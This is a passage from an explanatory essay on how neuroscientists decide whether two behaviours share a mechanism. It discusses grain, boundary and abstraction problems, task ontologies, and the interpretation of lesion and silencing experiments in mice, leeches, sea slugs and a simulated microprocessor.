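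Their main evidence is a 2020 study by Salehi and colleagues, who divided the brain into functional regions while people were in different conditions. The boundaries were consistent within each condition but changed reproducibly between conditions, even though the researchers started from the same map each time. This is a problem for the MP criterion, which compares the components at work in one context with those at work in another. If researchers draw new boundaries for each task, the lists of components will differ before they have compared any activities. If they use one fixed map, a region may combine two parts that work separately in one of the contexts.

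The problem may be less serious than it looks. De Wit and Matheson themselves note that different methods of grouping brain activity produce different maps, so some boundaries may depend as much on the method as on the brain. Cells also don't move when a boundary shifts, so researchers can divide the brain into small patches that stay the same in both contexts and ask whether the patches work together differently. They can then treat the difference as a change in how the same components are organised, which the criterion can compare.

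Finer measurements will also reveal more differences, including some that few people would treat as grounds for splitting a phenomenon in two. De Wit and Matheson cite a 2013 experiment in which people in a scanner watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles. Almost every region of the cortex shifted its responses towards whatever the person was looking for. If each shift counts as a new kind of activity, looking for a person and looking for a car are different phenomena, but if the activity is "responding more strongly to whatever one is looking for", they are the same phenomenon and the search target is only a context factor.

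## Which differences between mechanisms count

Looking for a person and looking for a car can count as one phenomenon or two, depending on the **grain** of the description. Grain is how finely a description divides up a mechanism, and so which differences it treats as differences in kind. Researchers can't determine from even the best recordings which grain to use or where a mechanism stops and its surroundings begin, and the number of mechanisms can depend on that boundary alone.

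### Two gates or one circuit

Suppose a box has two buttons, x and y, a lamp on the front and a switch, c, on the back. When the switch is at 0, the lamp lights if someone presses either button or both, a rule called OR. When the switch is at 1, the lamp lights if someone presses exactly one button, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Someone who tested each switch setting separately would find two rules and might expect two mechanisms inside the box.

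A single formula covers both positions:

lamp = OR(x, y) AND NOT(c AND x AND y)

When c is 0, the expression after NOT is always 0, so the lamp follows OR. When c is 1, pressing both buttons makes that expression 1, so the lamp stays off.

| x | y | Lamp when c = 0 | Lamp when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0 | 1 | on | on |
| 1 | 0 | on | on |
| 1 | 1 | on | off |

One engineer might build the box from this formula, so that a single OR gate works in both switch positions. Another might install an OR gate and a separate XOR gate, and use the switch to connect one or the other to the lamp. The two boxes behave identically in all eight combinations of x, y and c, so nobody could tell them apart without opening them up. But if the OR gate breaks and always gives 0, the lamp never lights in the first box, while in the second it fails only when the switch is at 0. This difference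 comes from the wiring and doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know about the box.

The wiring still doesn't determine the number of mechanisms. If we count the switch as outside the mechanism, the first engineer's box contains a mechanism that follows OR in one context and XOR in another. If we count the switch as inside, the box contains one circuit with three inputs that always follows the same rule. The second engineer's box allows the same choice, since its two gates and the switch also make up one circuit with three inputs.

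The MP criterion doesn't give a clear answer either. In the first engineer's box, the gate that computes "c AND x AND y" gives 0 whenever the switch is at 0. If the gate got stuck at 0, nobody would notice in that position, which suggests it is at work only when the switch is at 1. The CAOs would then differ between the contexts. But if the gate got stuck at 1, the lamp would never light in either position, which suggests the gate had been contributing all along by staying off. Before comparing the CAOs, a researcher has to decide whether staying off counts as an activity.

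### Context as an input

Treating the context as one more input is also a standard technique in causal discovery, a field that tries to work out from data which variables affect which. In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2020) pool datasets collected in different contexts, such as different laboratories or groups of patients, and add variables that record the context of each measurement. The other variables describe the system under study. They write that where to draw the line between system and context is "a choice of the modeler" and not an objective property of nature.

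In their models, each system variable X depends on some of the other system variables, on the context C and on unmeasured influences E:

X = f(other system variables, C, E)

Suppose X follows rule f<sub>A</sub> in context A and rule f<sub>B</sub> in context B. Then f is "use f<sub>A</sub> if C is A, and f<sub>B</sub> if C is B". For the box, X is the lamp and C is the switch.

This works however different the two rules are. A single function could even describe a hair dryer and a piano, if C recorded which one someone was using. So the use of one equation for both contexts is no evidence that one mechanism produces the behaviour in both. Mooij and colleagues don't claim that it is. They use "causal mechanism" to mean a function that gives a variable's value from its causes, whichever parts produce that value.

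Combining contexts can also hide a difference. In an example from Mooij and colleagues, a car's engine drives the wheels when the car goes uphill, and the wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill. A causal diagram that covers both contexts needs an arrow in each direction, so it contains a loop that exists in neither context. The equations still show which direction applies in each context, but someone who looked only at the diagram could make a lumping error.

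Facts put some limits on what can count as context. Mooij and colleagues often assume "exogeneity", which means that nothing in the system affects the context. This assumption is safe for a person's age, or for a camera that experimenters assign at random. It can fail when the context is a treatment that a doctor chooses after examining the patient, because the results of the examination affect the choice. It would also fail in a study of how hunger affects eating, since eating reduces hunger. A model that treated hunger as purely external would leave out that effect.

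However, exogeneity doesn't determine where the mechanism's boundary lies. In the cartoon experiment, the camera was outside the participants, but the process by which they registered being watched was inside them. A psychologist could count that process as part of the mechanism for rating cartoons or as a separate process that acts on that mechanism.

A context variable may also include changes that its name doesn't mention. In another of Mooij and colleagues' examples, some plants receive sugar dissolved in water and others receive nothing. A researcher who records only the sugar may wrongly conclude that it makes plants grow. Similarly, participants in the camera groups also heard the experimenter announce a recording, and the camera and the announcement could have acted on different processes.

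### Three problems and the cycle of kinds

A wiring diagram of the brain doesn't show where one mechanism ends and another begins, and researchers often disagree about what the mechanisms are for. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) describes three problems that arise when researchers use mechanisms to decide which mental capacities people have.

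The **operationalisation problem** is how to show that a task measures the capacity it is meant to measure, and that two tasks measure the same capacity. The main example is response inhibition, the capacity to hold back an action one is about to perform. In the stop-signal task, a person might press a key whenever a face appears, unless a stop signal follows. The later the signal comes, the more often people press anyway, because they finish preparing the movement before they can stop it. Researchers estimate how long each person takes to stop, and treat a short time as a sign of good inhibition.

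In the Simon task, people sometimes have to respond on the opposite side from what they see, for example by pressing a button on the left when a shape appears on the right. This usually slows them down. The standard explanation is that they automatically start to prepare a response on the right and have to interrupt it.

Researchers use both tasks to study response inhibition, but the Simon task might instead measure how people select one response over another. Francken and colleagues argue that agreement between the tasks provides little evidence that they measure the same thing, because it counts as confirmation only if researchers have already decided that they do. This argument is slightly too strong. If people who did well on one task also did well on the other, that would be some evidence of a shared capacity, although both scores might just reflect general response speed.

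Many researchers look to the brain to settle whether the two tasks measure the same capacity. They reason that the tasks do if they share a mechanism and don't otherwise. In 2009, for example, McDermott and colleagues found that remembering word lists and remembering events from one's own life activated partly different brain regions, although researchers routinely use both to study memory. But this strategy requires a way to tell whether two mechanisms are the same, which raises the other two problems.

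The **abstraction problem** is to decide which differences between mechanisms matter. It also arises for the MP criterion, which counts only differences in kind. Any physical difference between two mechanisms is also a causal difference, so researchers must ignore some causal facts to say that the two mechanisms are of the same kind.

The **boundary problem** is deciding what belongs to a mechanism and what is only background. Francken and colleagues use magnets to distinguish it from the problem of abstraction. Whether a lodestone and an electromagnet are the same kind of thing is a question about abstraction, while whether the electromagnet's power source is part of the magnet is a question about its boundary. The position of the switch in the box with the lamp also raises a boundary problem.

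The three problems form a loop that Francken and colleagues call the **cycle of kinds**. They trace only part of the loop for the stop-signal and Simon tasks, but an imaginary experiment can illustrate all of it. Suppose a researcher scans people's brains during both tasks. For the stop-signal task, she subtracts activity on trials without a stop signal from activity on trials with one. For the Simon task, she subtracts activity on trials where the two sides match from activity on trials where they conflict. Region F shows extra activity in both comparisons, while region M shows it only in the Simon task.

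The two mechanisms are the same at a coarse grain, because each cancels a movement the person has started to prepare. They differ at a finer grain, because a successful stop-signal trial ends without movement, while a Simon trial ends with a movement on the other side. If further experiments show that M selects that other movement, the researcher has to decide whether M is part of the mechanism for response inhibition or merely works alongside it.

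If response inhibition means holding back an action, then selecting a replacement is a separate job. But the researcher was using the scans to find out whether that definition picks out one capacity. Her subtractions also rely on the definition, because she chose comparison trials that she believed involved less inhibition and were otherwise similar. To justify that belief, she has to explain what each task measures, which was the problem she started with.

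### Whether another round helps

Francken and colleagues think the circle is workable because researchers need not return to exactly the same question each time they go round it. They compare it to the history of temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes it. People began with the feeling of hotness and moved beyond it as they revised their measurements and concepts in light of each other.

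Francken and colleagues take their detailed example from vision. People's expectations help them to make out a picture in a noisy image. On one theory, the brain suppresses the expected part of the signal and passes on only the errors. On another, it sharpens the expected part. In both theories the brain uses predictions to improve perception, so at a coarse grain they describe the same mechanism, but at a finer grain they describe different ones. In 2012, Kok and colleagues used sounds to lead people to expect certain striped patterns, and argued from the results that the brain sharpens the expected signal. Francken and colleagues conclude that this settled the abstraction problem, at least for now.

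The experiment seems to have addressed which mechanism was operating, whereas the abstraction problem is whether two mechanisms would be of the same kind if both existed. Francken and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the brain might suppress expected signals in other circumstances. If it does, researchers will still have to decide whether it has one way of using predictions or two.

The case for iteration is stronger if each round produces a prediction that could fail. If the stop-signal and Simon tasks depend on the same capacity, practising one might improve performance on the other, and impairing that capacity should impair performance on both. If these predictions failed, researchers would have a reason to redefine response inhibition or stop using one of the tasks to measure it. Without such tests, they might only be making their concepts more consistent with each other.

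Francken and colleagues concede that researchers might get stuck in a "local minimum", an arrangement of tasks, capacities and mechanisms that no small change would improve, even though a very different arrangement would work better. Two groups could check this by starting with different definitions of response inhibition and revising them in response to the same experiments. If they ended up with the same categories, the evidence would have largely determined the result. If not, the result would depend partly on each group's starting definition.

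### One dataset, several verdicts

The disagreement affects how a particular experiment is interpreted. Suppose the researcher scanned 60 people and got the results for F and M described above. People who stopped faster also tended to be slowed less by conflict in the Simon task, but the correlation was only 0.2. With 60 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.43, so the scores could be unrelated or fairly closely related.

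Some philosophers and scientists would use the mechanisms to decide how many capacities there are. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) argues that disorders are "objectively grounded features of the causal structure of the mind/brain", and that a disorder's features go together because a network of mutually reinforcing mechanisms produces them. Someone who took the same view of mental capacities would advise the researcher to find out what F and M do. If F cancels movements in both tasks, that is one capacity, and whatever M adds is another. Even this approach may not give an exact count. The paper compares disorders to species, which have typical and marginal members, and the Simon task could be a marginal case of response inhibition.

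Carl Craver co-wrote that paper, but in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) he had argued that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into how scientists sort mechanisms. Convention helps determine which mechanisms define a category, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. He therefore doubted that mechanisms could objectively settle scientists' disagreements about categories. The two views are compatible if the mechanisms are real but people's purposes determine which ones they sort by.

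A doctor looking for a drug to help impulsive patients might lump the two tasks together, because a drug that acts on F could affect both. An engineer who wants to know how quickly pilots respond when a warning light and its button are on opposite sides also has to consider M, and might do better to treat the tasks separately.

Francken and colleagues accept that several sets of categories can be legitimate, but only if those categories fit the causal facts. If damage to F impaired stopping but had no effect on the Simon task, the doctor would no longer have a reason to lump the two together. The researcher should therefore state her purpose, her grain and the boundary of the mechanism before she compares the scans. The choice of grain also affects whether two artificial networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face count as running the same algorithm.

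The philosopher Jacqueline Sullivan is more worried about the tasks. As Francken and colleagues report, she argues that experimental practice in parts of neuroscience is so poorly coordinated that it holds back explanation and classification. Researchers may use the same name for a capacity to mean different things, and their versions of a task may differ in ways that affect which mechanism people use. The stop-signal task alone has many versions, including some for monkeys, rats and sheep.

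On Sullivan's view, the researcher should treat her results as findings about her two versions of the tasks until other laboratories get similar results with carefully matched versions. This is good advice, especially for anyone who wants to combine experiments. But it doesn't remove the abstraction problem, because even perfectly coordinated laboratories would have to choose how much detail to use in describing the mechanisms.

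*How to build a cognitive ontology* (Francken, 2025) proposes starting with the tasks and no longer treating evidence about the brain as decisive. Its method, the **task ontologies** approach, has five steps. Researchers collect the tasks used to study a capacity, then group them separately by each of several criteria. These might include how similar the brain activity is, how similar experts judge the tasks to be, and how the tasks are related historically. Researchers then weight the criteria to suit their purpose and combine the groupings into one. They test the result in its intended use, then name each group.

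Francken illustrates this with five tasks for working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind for a short time. In one task people simply repeat a series of digits, and in another they must keep updating what they remember. In her hypothetical analysis, the tasks fall into two groups, one for maintaining information and one for manipulating it.

The weights can determine whether a researcher lumps two tasks together or splits them. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the stop-signal and Simon tasks is 0.4 in brain activity, 0.8 in experts' judgement and 0.9 in their history. If she gives these criteria weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the overall similarity is 0.57. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, it is 0.76. If she lumps tasks whose similarity exceeds 0.6, she splits these two under the first set of weights and lumps them under the second.

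Francken sees this flexibility as an advantage, because a clinic and a basic research laboratory may need different categories. But she leaves the procedures for weighting and testing to future work, and without them researchers can't tell whether their weights are reasonable. Two of the criteria may also preserve old mistakes. If textbooks have always described both tasks as measures of inhibition, experts will probably judge the tasks similar for that reason. The third criterion requires researchers to say how similar two patterns of brain activity are, so they still have to choose a grain.

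A realist might object that some underlying fact must determine which tasks belong together. Francken replies that this assumes too much about how the mind relates to the brain, and that looking for the fact in the brain leads back to the abstraction and boundary problems. She adds that a single correct set of criteria would be incompatible with having several legitimate sets of categories, but this won't persuade a realist, who denies that there are several. The fourth step of her method is a better defence. If one grouping predicted which patients a treatment would help and a rival grouping did not, even a realist would have reason to prefer the first for that purpose.

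Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, look instead at how capacities develop. Biologists call body parts **homologous** when they are the same part in different species, even if they look different or do different jobs. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous, but a dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin are not, though both are streamlined and used for swimming.

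Krickel and Goddu draw on work by DiFrisco, Love and Wagner, who explain the identity of a body part by a mechanism that is necessary for its development and that nothing else can replace. In insects, for example, one such mechanism involves the gene *Ultrabithorax*. When researchers switch this gene off, a forewing grows in place of the hindwing. Krickel and Goddu propose that two mental capacities are likewise the same if and only if the same developmental mechanism produces them. This mechanism includes learning and interaction with the environment as well as changes in the brain.

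Their main example is episodic memory, the ability to recall particular experiences and when and where they happened. Humans, monkeys and rodents all seem to lose memories from early life, and in these species adults carry the very young around. Glenberg and Hayes proposed in 2016 that animals need to move around by themselves to tune the hippocampal cells that represent places. If so, a single developmental mechanism might explain both episodic memory and its absence in infancy. The proposal predicts that children who start moving around unusually late should form lasting memories later, other things being equal. Krickel and Goddu acknowledge that this tuning is probably not enough to produce episodic memory, and that other capacities probably depend on the tuning too.

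On their account, scans of 60 adults can't show whether the stop-signal and Simon tasks use the same capacity. The researcher would need to find out how children acquire the ability to stop an action and the ability to overcome a conflict between sides, and whether both depend on the same developmental mechanism. The answer might be worth knowing, but the question about CAOs is a different one. Arms and wings have the same developmental origin, yet they work differently in adults. Two tasks could likewise draw on capacities with a shared origin while using different parts of the adult brain, so knowing about that origin would be little help in predicting the effects of damage to F.

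Krickel and Goddu also need a way to decide when two developmental mechanisms are the same. They concede in a note that sameness is sometimes vague, and that researchers often settle it according to what they want to explain. Researchers therefore can't avoid choosing how finely to distinguish mechanisms by studying child development instead of adult brains.

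## Disabling and stimulating parts in different contexts

Scans of 60 adults can show that region F is active in both the stop-signal and the Simon task, but not that either task depends on it. To test whether they do, the researcher could briefly disable F during each task and compare how much performance drops. If people got worse at stopping but handled conflict as well as before, F's activity in the Simon task might be a by-product. If they got worse at both, F would matter to both, although it might do something different in each.

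Researchers can silence a patch of mouse cortex for a second or two with **optogenetics**. They use mice whose inhibitory neurons respond to blue light, so shining the light on a patch makes those neurons shut down their neighbours. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision* reports an experiment in which researchers silenced 52 sites, each on about 1.4% of trials, while mice judged whether a pattern was stronger on the left or the right. Earlier recordings had shown activity related to the stimulus in a few areas and activity related to the movement in many more. Silencing a site biased the choice between left and right in direct proportion to how strongly the site encoded the stimulus. The researchers could not have learned from the recordings alone which kind of activity mattered for that choice.

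### Equal on one scale, unequal on another

Comparing the effects of disabling a part across contexts is harder than measuring the effect in one. Suppose disabling a part lowers the average score on a task from 90 to 60 out of 100 in one context and from 60 to 40 in another. The part contributes more in the first context if researchers measure the loss in points (30 versus 20), but equally in both if they measure it as a share of the original score (one third).

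| Measure of the loss | From 90 to 60 | From 60 to 40 | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 30 | 20 | First context |
| Share of the score | 33% | 33% | Neither |
| Share of the score above guessing, if guessing earns 20 | 43% | 50% | Second context |

The right measure depends on how the part works with the rest of the mechanism. Suppose success requires two independent steps in sequence, and the part carries out one of them. The chance of success is then the product of the two steps' chances. If disabling the part cuts the chance for its step from 1 to 2/3, and the other step succeeds 90% of the time in the first context and 60% in the second, the scores fall as in the example. The part contributes the same in both contexts, so the right measure is the share of the score lost.

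Now suppose people have two independent routes to the right answer, one of which runs through the part, and fail only when both routes fail. Without the part, they fail 40% of the time in the first context and 60% in the second, so these must be the failure rates of the other route. With the part, they fail 10% and 40% of the time. The route through the part therefore fails 25% of the time in the first context (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1) and about 67% in the second (0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4). On this account, the part is much more useful in the first context, although the four scores haven't changed.

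State-trace analysis raised the same problem for interactions between factors, and the remedies are similar. Researchers can adjust the difficulty so that both contexts start at the same score. If both start at 80 and disabling the part lowers one to 60 and the other to 70, the first loss is larger on any scale that ranks the scores in the same order. However, adjusting the difficulty may itself change how people do the task. If disabling the part improves performance in one context and worsens it in the other, that difference also holds on any such scale. So does a loss in only one context, unless the other score was already too low to fall much or came from a test so easy that almost anyone would pass.

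### Circuits for two kinds of movement

Researchers can make the most detailed comparisons in small animals, because they can find the same neuron in each individual. A medicinal leech swims by sending waves along its body and crawls by lengthening and shortening it. Each movement depends on a **central pattern generator**, a group of neurons that can produce a rhythm without receiving a rhythmic signal.

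Briggman and Kristan (2006), in *Imaging Dedicated and Multifunctional Neural Circuits Generating Distinct Behaviors*, asked whether swimming and crawling have separate generators. They used a voltage-sensitive dye to record from about 80% of the roughly 400 neurons in one segment's cluster of nerve cells, and triggered both rhythms in the same preparation. They found 90 cells that oscillated in time with swimming and 188 that oscillated in time with crawling, including 84 that did both. So 93% of the swimming cells also took part in crawling, but only 45% of the crawling cells took part in swimming, and the first percentage alone would make the circuits seem more alike than they are.

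A cell can oscillate with a rhythm just because it receives input from the cells that produce the rhythm, so Briggman and Kristan studied two of the cells individually. Cell 255 oscillated with both rhythms and could disturb both, which is good evidence that it influences each. Cell 257 was an interneuron (a neuron that connects other neurons) dedicated to crawling. The two circuits therefore share some working parts but are not identical. The imaging alone couldn't show how many of the 84 shared cells could also disturb both rhythms, as cell 255 did.

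Stimulating a neuron can also have different effects in different surroundings. Esch, Mesce and Kristan (2002), in *Evidence for Sequential Decision Making in the Medicinal Leech*, described a pair of interneurons in the leech's brain that could start either swimming or crawling, depending on the depth of the fluid around the animal. The neurons seem to contribute to a decision to move rather than to swimming or crawling specifically, while information about the surroundings determines how the leech moves. Fluid depth is then a context factor if researchers want to explain how the leech starts moving, but if they want to explain swimming, it separates two phenomena, swimming and crawling.

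Crawling and swimming also differ in how much they depend on the head. *Keeping It Together* (Puhl and Mesce, 2010) used a sucrose solution to reversibly block signals travelling down from the head in nearly intact leeches. The leeches stopped crawling but could still swim. Puhl and Mesce concluded that signals from the head activate and coordinate the crawling generators in the segments.

This is only a single dissociation, so perhaps both movements benefit from the same signals and crawling needs more of them. Even if the head signals matter only for crawling, they may select or start a rhythm that largely shared cells then produce. *Electrophysiological Activity of Multifunctional and Behaviorally Specialized Spinal Neurons Involved in Swimming, Scratching, and Flexion Reflex in Turtles* proposes a similar arrangement, based on recordings which suggest that specialised neurons help trigger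 scratching by shifting a multifunctional generator away from swimming. Nobody disabled those neurons in that study, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

### A neuron that drives crawling while silent

The sea slug *Tritonia* escapes a predator by swimming, flexing its whole body up and down. It then crawls away on cilia, tiny beating hairs on its foot. Swimming is brief, rhythmic and muscular, whereas crawling is prolonged and steady. Popescu and Frost (2002), in *Highly Dissimilar Behaviors Mediated by a Multifunctional Network in the Marine Mollusk*, found that the network of neurons for swimming also helps to produce crawling.

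The dorsal swim interneurons (DSIs) are part of the swimming generator, and they directly excite the two neurons then known to make the cilia beat. Stimulating a single DSI made an intact slug crawl on a treadmill. After a swim, the DSIs kept firing at a raised rate for nearly an hour, about as long as freely moving slugs kept crawling. When the researchers silenced the DSIs during that period, the neurons that drive the cilia fired much less or stopped.

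Stimulation shows that a DSI can cause crawling, and silencing shows that the DSIs normally supply much of the drive to the cilia neurons after a swim. Few other cases have both kinds of evidence. The DSIs fire in bursts during the swim and steadily during the crawl, so the same components are active in different ways. If bursting and steady firing differ in kind, swimming and crawling would count as two phenomena under the MP criterion. That seems reasonable, because the rhythm of the bursts is part of what defines the swim.

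Another member of the swimming generator, C2, falls silent once the swim is over, so for decades researchers had no reason to think it was involved in crawling. Hill, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Surprising multifunctionality of a Tritonia swim CPG neuron*, made C2 fire briefly and found that the cilia then beat strongly for about 30 seconds. C2's known connections to the two cilia neurons could not explain the effect, but dye recordings revealed other candidate crawling neurons that C2 strongly excites. C2's firing during the swim seems to start the crawl that follows.

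Anyone comparing recordings from the two behaviours would have left C2 off the list of parts involved in crawling. But stimulating C2 doesn't show how much a natural crawl depends on it. The obvious check would be to silence C2 during the swim, but C2 helps produce the swim, so silencing it could disrupt both behaviours. Researchers might avoid this problem by silencing C2 only during the last few bursts of the swim.

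In *Circuits and the single neuron*, a commentary on the experiment, Paul Katz, who also studies *Tritonia*, also concludes that different mechanisms can drive a behaviour that looks the same throughout, because different neurons seem to drive the early and late phases of the crawl. If the slug crawls the same way in both phases, this is multiple realisation, but if it crawls faster at first, the MP criterion could split the crawl in two.

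### When the cortex is needed

Mice can make similar choices with different parts of the cortex. In *Task-Dependent Changes in the Large-Scale Dynamics and Necessity of Cortical Regions*, Pinto and colleagues (2019) trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right at the end. In one version, a visible landmark marked the correct arm, and in another, the mice had to keep track of evidence about which way to turn. Only a few regions impaired performance with the landmark when silenced, but areas across much of the cortex did so when the mice had to accumulate evidence or remember it.

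*Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, a later account of the evidence task, describes a 3-metre maze. Small towers appeared along both walls for the first 2 metres, each for 200 milliseconds. The mouse then ran the last metre without towers and turned towards the side that had had more of them.

The effects may be widespread because counting towers is harder, so any disturbance does more damage. Comparing the sizes of the losses cannot rule this out, for the reasons given in the worked example, but the kind of loss is more informative. In the later experiment, with 28 mice, the positions of the towers varied at random, so the team could estimate how much the towers at each stage of the maze influenced the choice. Briefly silencing different areas disrupted the use of evidence over different spans of time. General difficulty would not obviously produce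 that pattern, although areas could still differ in how sensitive they are to difficulty.

In *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022) gave mice different training and then tested them on the same simple navigation task. Silencing the posterior parietal and retrosplenial cortex had little effect on performance in mice that had learned only the simple task, but badly impaired it in mice that had previously learned more complex tasks, with delays or changing associations.

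The current task was the same for both groups, so it cannot explain this difference. The mice's past learning, which many experimenters would treat as a context factor, affected which parts they used. If both groups really behaved the same way when nothing was silenced, the result is multiple realisation. A finer measure, such as where in the maze each mouse began to turn, might still reveal a difference in behaviour. Another inactivation study, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions*, found that performance in a flexible navigation task depended most on these two areas and the visual areas, and much less on areas nearer the front. A laboratory that used only that task might conclude that navigation in general requires the areas it depended on most.

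Other experiments change the context and keep the mouse and the stimulus the same. *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation* describes mice that learned to lick after a touch on a whisker in one context but not in another. On half of the trials, the researchers used light to silence points on a 1-millimetre grid across the left side of the cortex. On the other half, they aimed the light outside the brain, so that the mice saw a similar flash on every trial. Silencing the areas that process whisker touch or the premotor areas further forward made mice lick less often after a touch in both contexts. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex made them lick more often after a touch.

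These results suggest that much of the route from touch to licking is shared across contexts, and that the retrosplenial cortex helps suppress licking when the context makes it inappropriate. In the MP criterion's terms, responding and refraining may share most of their components but differ in how those components are organised. The shared losses are not conclusive, because if a mouse already rarely licks in one context, its licking there cannot fall much further.

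The size of such effects is also ambiguous when the measure is itself a percentage. In a similar task, *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* reports reductions in the probability of licking of 52% for a frontal area called ALM, 38% for the primary whisker area and 13% for the auditory cortex. If a mouse normally licks on 80% of trials, a 52% reduction could mean a fall of 52 percentage points, to 28%, or a fall of 52% of the starting rate, to about 38%. The order of the areas within one context is the same either way, but when effects are compared across two contexts with different starting rates, which effect is larger could depend on the way the reduction is calculated.

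### Similar choices, different computations

Silencing a whole area can show that both contexts depend on it without showing how it handles them. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante and colleagues (2013) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that watched coloured, moving dots and reported either the main colour or the main direction of motion, depending on a cue. Information about both features was present there in both contexts, which didn't fit the idea that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches this area. An artificial network trained on the same task suggested another solution, in which the connections within the network let only the relevant feature have a lasting effect on the choice.

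Pagan and colleagues argued in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (*Nature*, 2025) that this solution is one of several. They trained rats on a similar task, using brief sounds that came from the left or right and were high or low in pitch. A cue told the rat whether to respond to the side or the pitch. The team showed mathematically that, under assumptions the data supported, a network must solve the task by some combination of three methods.

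A simplified version shows what they are. Each sound produces a burst of activity in the network. Let *a* be the part of the burst that already favours one choice, *b* the part that does not, and *q* the proportion of *b* that the network's own activity later converts into support for that choice. Then:

lasting effect on the choice = a + qb

Suppose a sound should have an effect of 1 when its pitch matters and 0 when it doesn't. The context could change *a* from 1 to 0 while *b* stays at 0. It could change *b* from 1 to 0 while *a* stays at 0 and *q* at 1. Or, as in Mante and colleagues' account, it could change *q* from 1 to 0 while *a* stays at 0 and *b* at 1, which leaves the burst unchanged. The lasting effect is the same in all three cases, and so is the choice if nothing else differs.

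The three methods differ in timing. A change in *a* affects the choice at once, but a change in *b* or *q* takes effect only as the network converts *b*. If the context acts on *a*, even a sound just before the rat responds should count differently in the two contexts. Pagan and colleagues found substantial differences between rats, although all performed well, and the behavioural and neural signs of each rat's solution agreed as the theory predicted. They also showed that the earlier monkey recordings were compatible with the full range of combinations. The 2013 account may therefore be right about some animals, but those recordings were not enough to distinguish it from the alternatives.

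Targeted stimulation could test this further. Experimenters would add the same amount of *b* directly to the network in both contexts. If the context acts on *q*, the added activity would affect the choice in only one context. If the context acts only on the burst itself, the added activity should have the same effect in both. This would require far more precise control than silencing an area, but silencing might ruin every rat's choices, whichever method the rat used.

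The distinction also affects how researchers count mechanisms. If the context changes *a* or *b*, a researcher could say that one network receives different inputs, and look for the cause further upstream. If the context changes *q*, the network itself works differently. Two rats with the same scores could therefore need different interpretations, and an average of their results might not describe either rat accurately.

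### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Nobody knows the full mechanism in these animals, so nobody can check whether researchers drew the right conclusion from disabling a part. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the method on a system whose workings engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip in early home computers and game consoles, running the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started.

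Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped one or two of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have called a transistor whose removal stopped only *Donkey Kong* a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

No transistor in the chip is dedicated to a single game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, that any program can use. Suppose one of them is needed to carry a digit during addition. In binary, 3 + 1 requires a carry from the last digit and 2 + 1 does not, so a chip without that transistor might get the first sum wrong and the second right. If *Donkey Kong* is the only one of three games that needs that carry while it starts, removing the transistor will stop only *Donkey Kong*. The transistor is part of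 the mechanism by which the chip runs that game, but a fourth game might need it too.

Like the gate in the box with the lamp, a transistor can be in use during a game that still runs without it. A broken transistor that always gives "no carry" does no harm when no carry is needed. Researchers who only disable parts can therefore mistake a general operation for a specialised one.

The study doesn't show how often neuroscientists make this mistake. A microprocessor is built to run any program, while evolution may have produced brain areas that really are specialised. Whether a game starts is also a crude measure of its behaviour. But the chip results are a good reason to test a supposedly specialised part in many more contexts and to look for the operation those contexts share. If a transistor mattered in every program that needed a certain carry operation and in no others, researchers would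 have learned what it does.

### Compensation, indirect effects and history

**Compensation** can create a false difference between contexts. Suppose part A matters equally in two contexts, but in the first, part B can take over if A fails. Disabling A leaves the score at 90 in the first context but lowers it to 50 in the second, so A seems to contribute only to the second. If disabling both parts lowered the score in the first context to 50 too, that would expose the error. Researchers would also need to disable B alone, because B might matter for some other reason.

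Individuals also differ in how well they compensate. Sakurai and colleagues found that the strength of the connections from C2 to another swimming neuron varied considerably between *Tritonia*, even though the animals made the same number of flexions per swim. Cutting a nerve that connects the two sides of the brain, however, impairs swimming more in some animals than in others, depending on the strength of a surviving connection. The circuit recovers within a day, as indirect connections that normally play a small role become a major source of excitation. Researchers who tested one context an hour after the cut and the other a day later could easily mistake recovery for an effect of context. They can avoid this by using brief, reversible silencing, or by testing each animal in both contexts at several times after the damage.

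A perturbation can also have **indirect effects** on parts that the researchers did not mean to alter. In the flexible navigation study, the light silenced neurons up to about a millimetre away. In the whisker experiments, silencing the forepaw area, a millimetre from the primary whisker area, did not reduce licking, so the effect of silencing the whisker area was probably not due to light spreading that far. Indirect effects through connections are harder to exclude, because silencing one area deprives others of its signals. Researchers can record from those other areas during the silencing. If their activity collapses in one context but not the other, the silenced area may matter only because it supports them. In that case, artificially restoring its usual signals should bring the behaviour back.

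Isolating part of the nervous system has similar risks. Mullins and Friesen (2012), in *The brain matters*, studied a leech neuron, cell E21, that starts and drives a regular swimming rhythm in a nerve cord without the head brain. Researchers commonly assume that circuits keep their properties when the brain is attached. Mullins and Friesen expected E21 to have the same effect with the brain in place, but it did not. Researchers who compare contexts in an isolated nerve cord therefore need to repeat the comparison at least once in a more intact animal.

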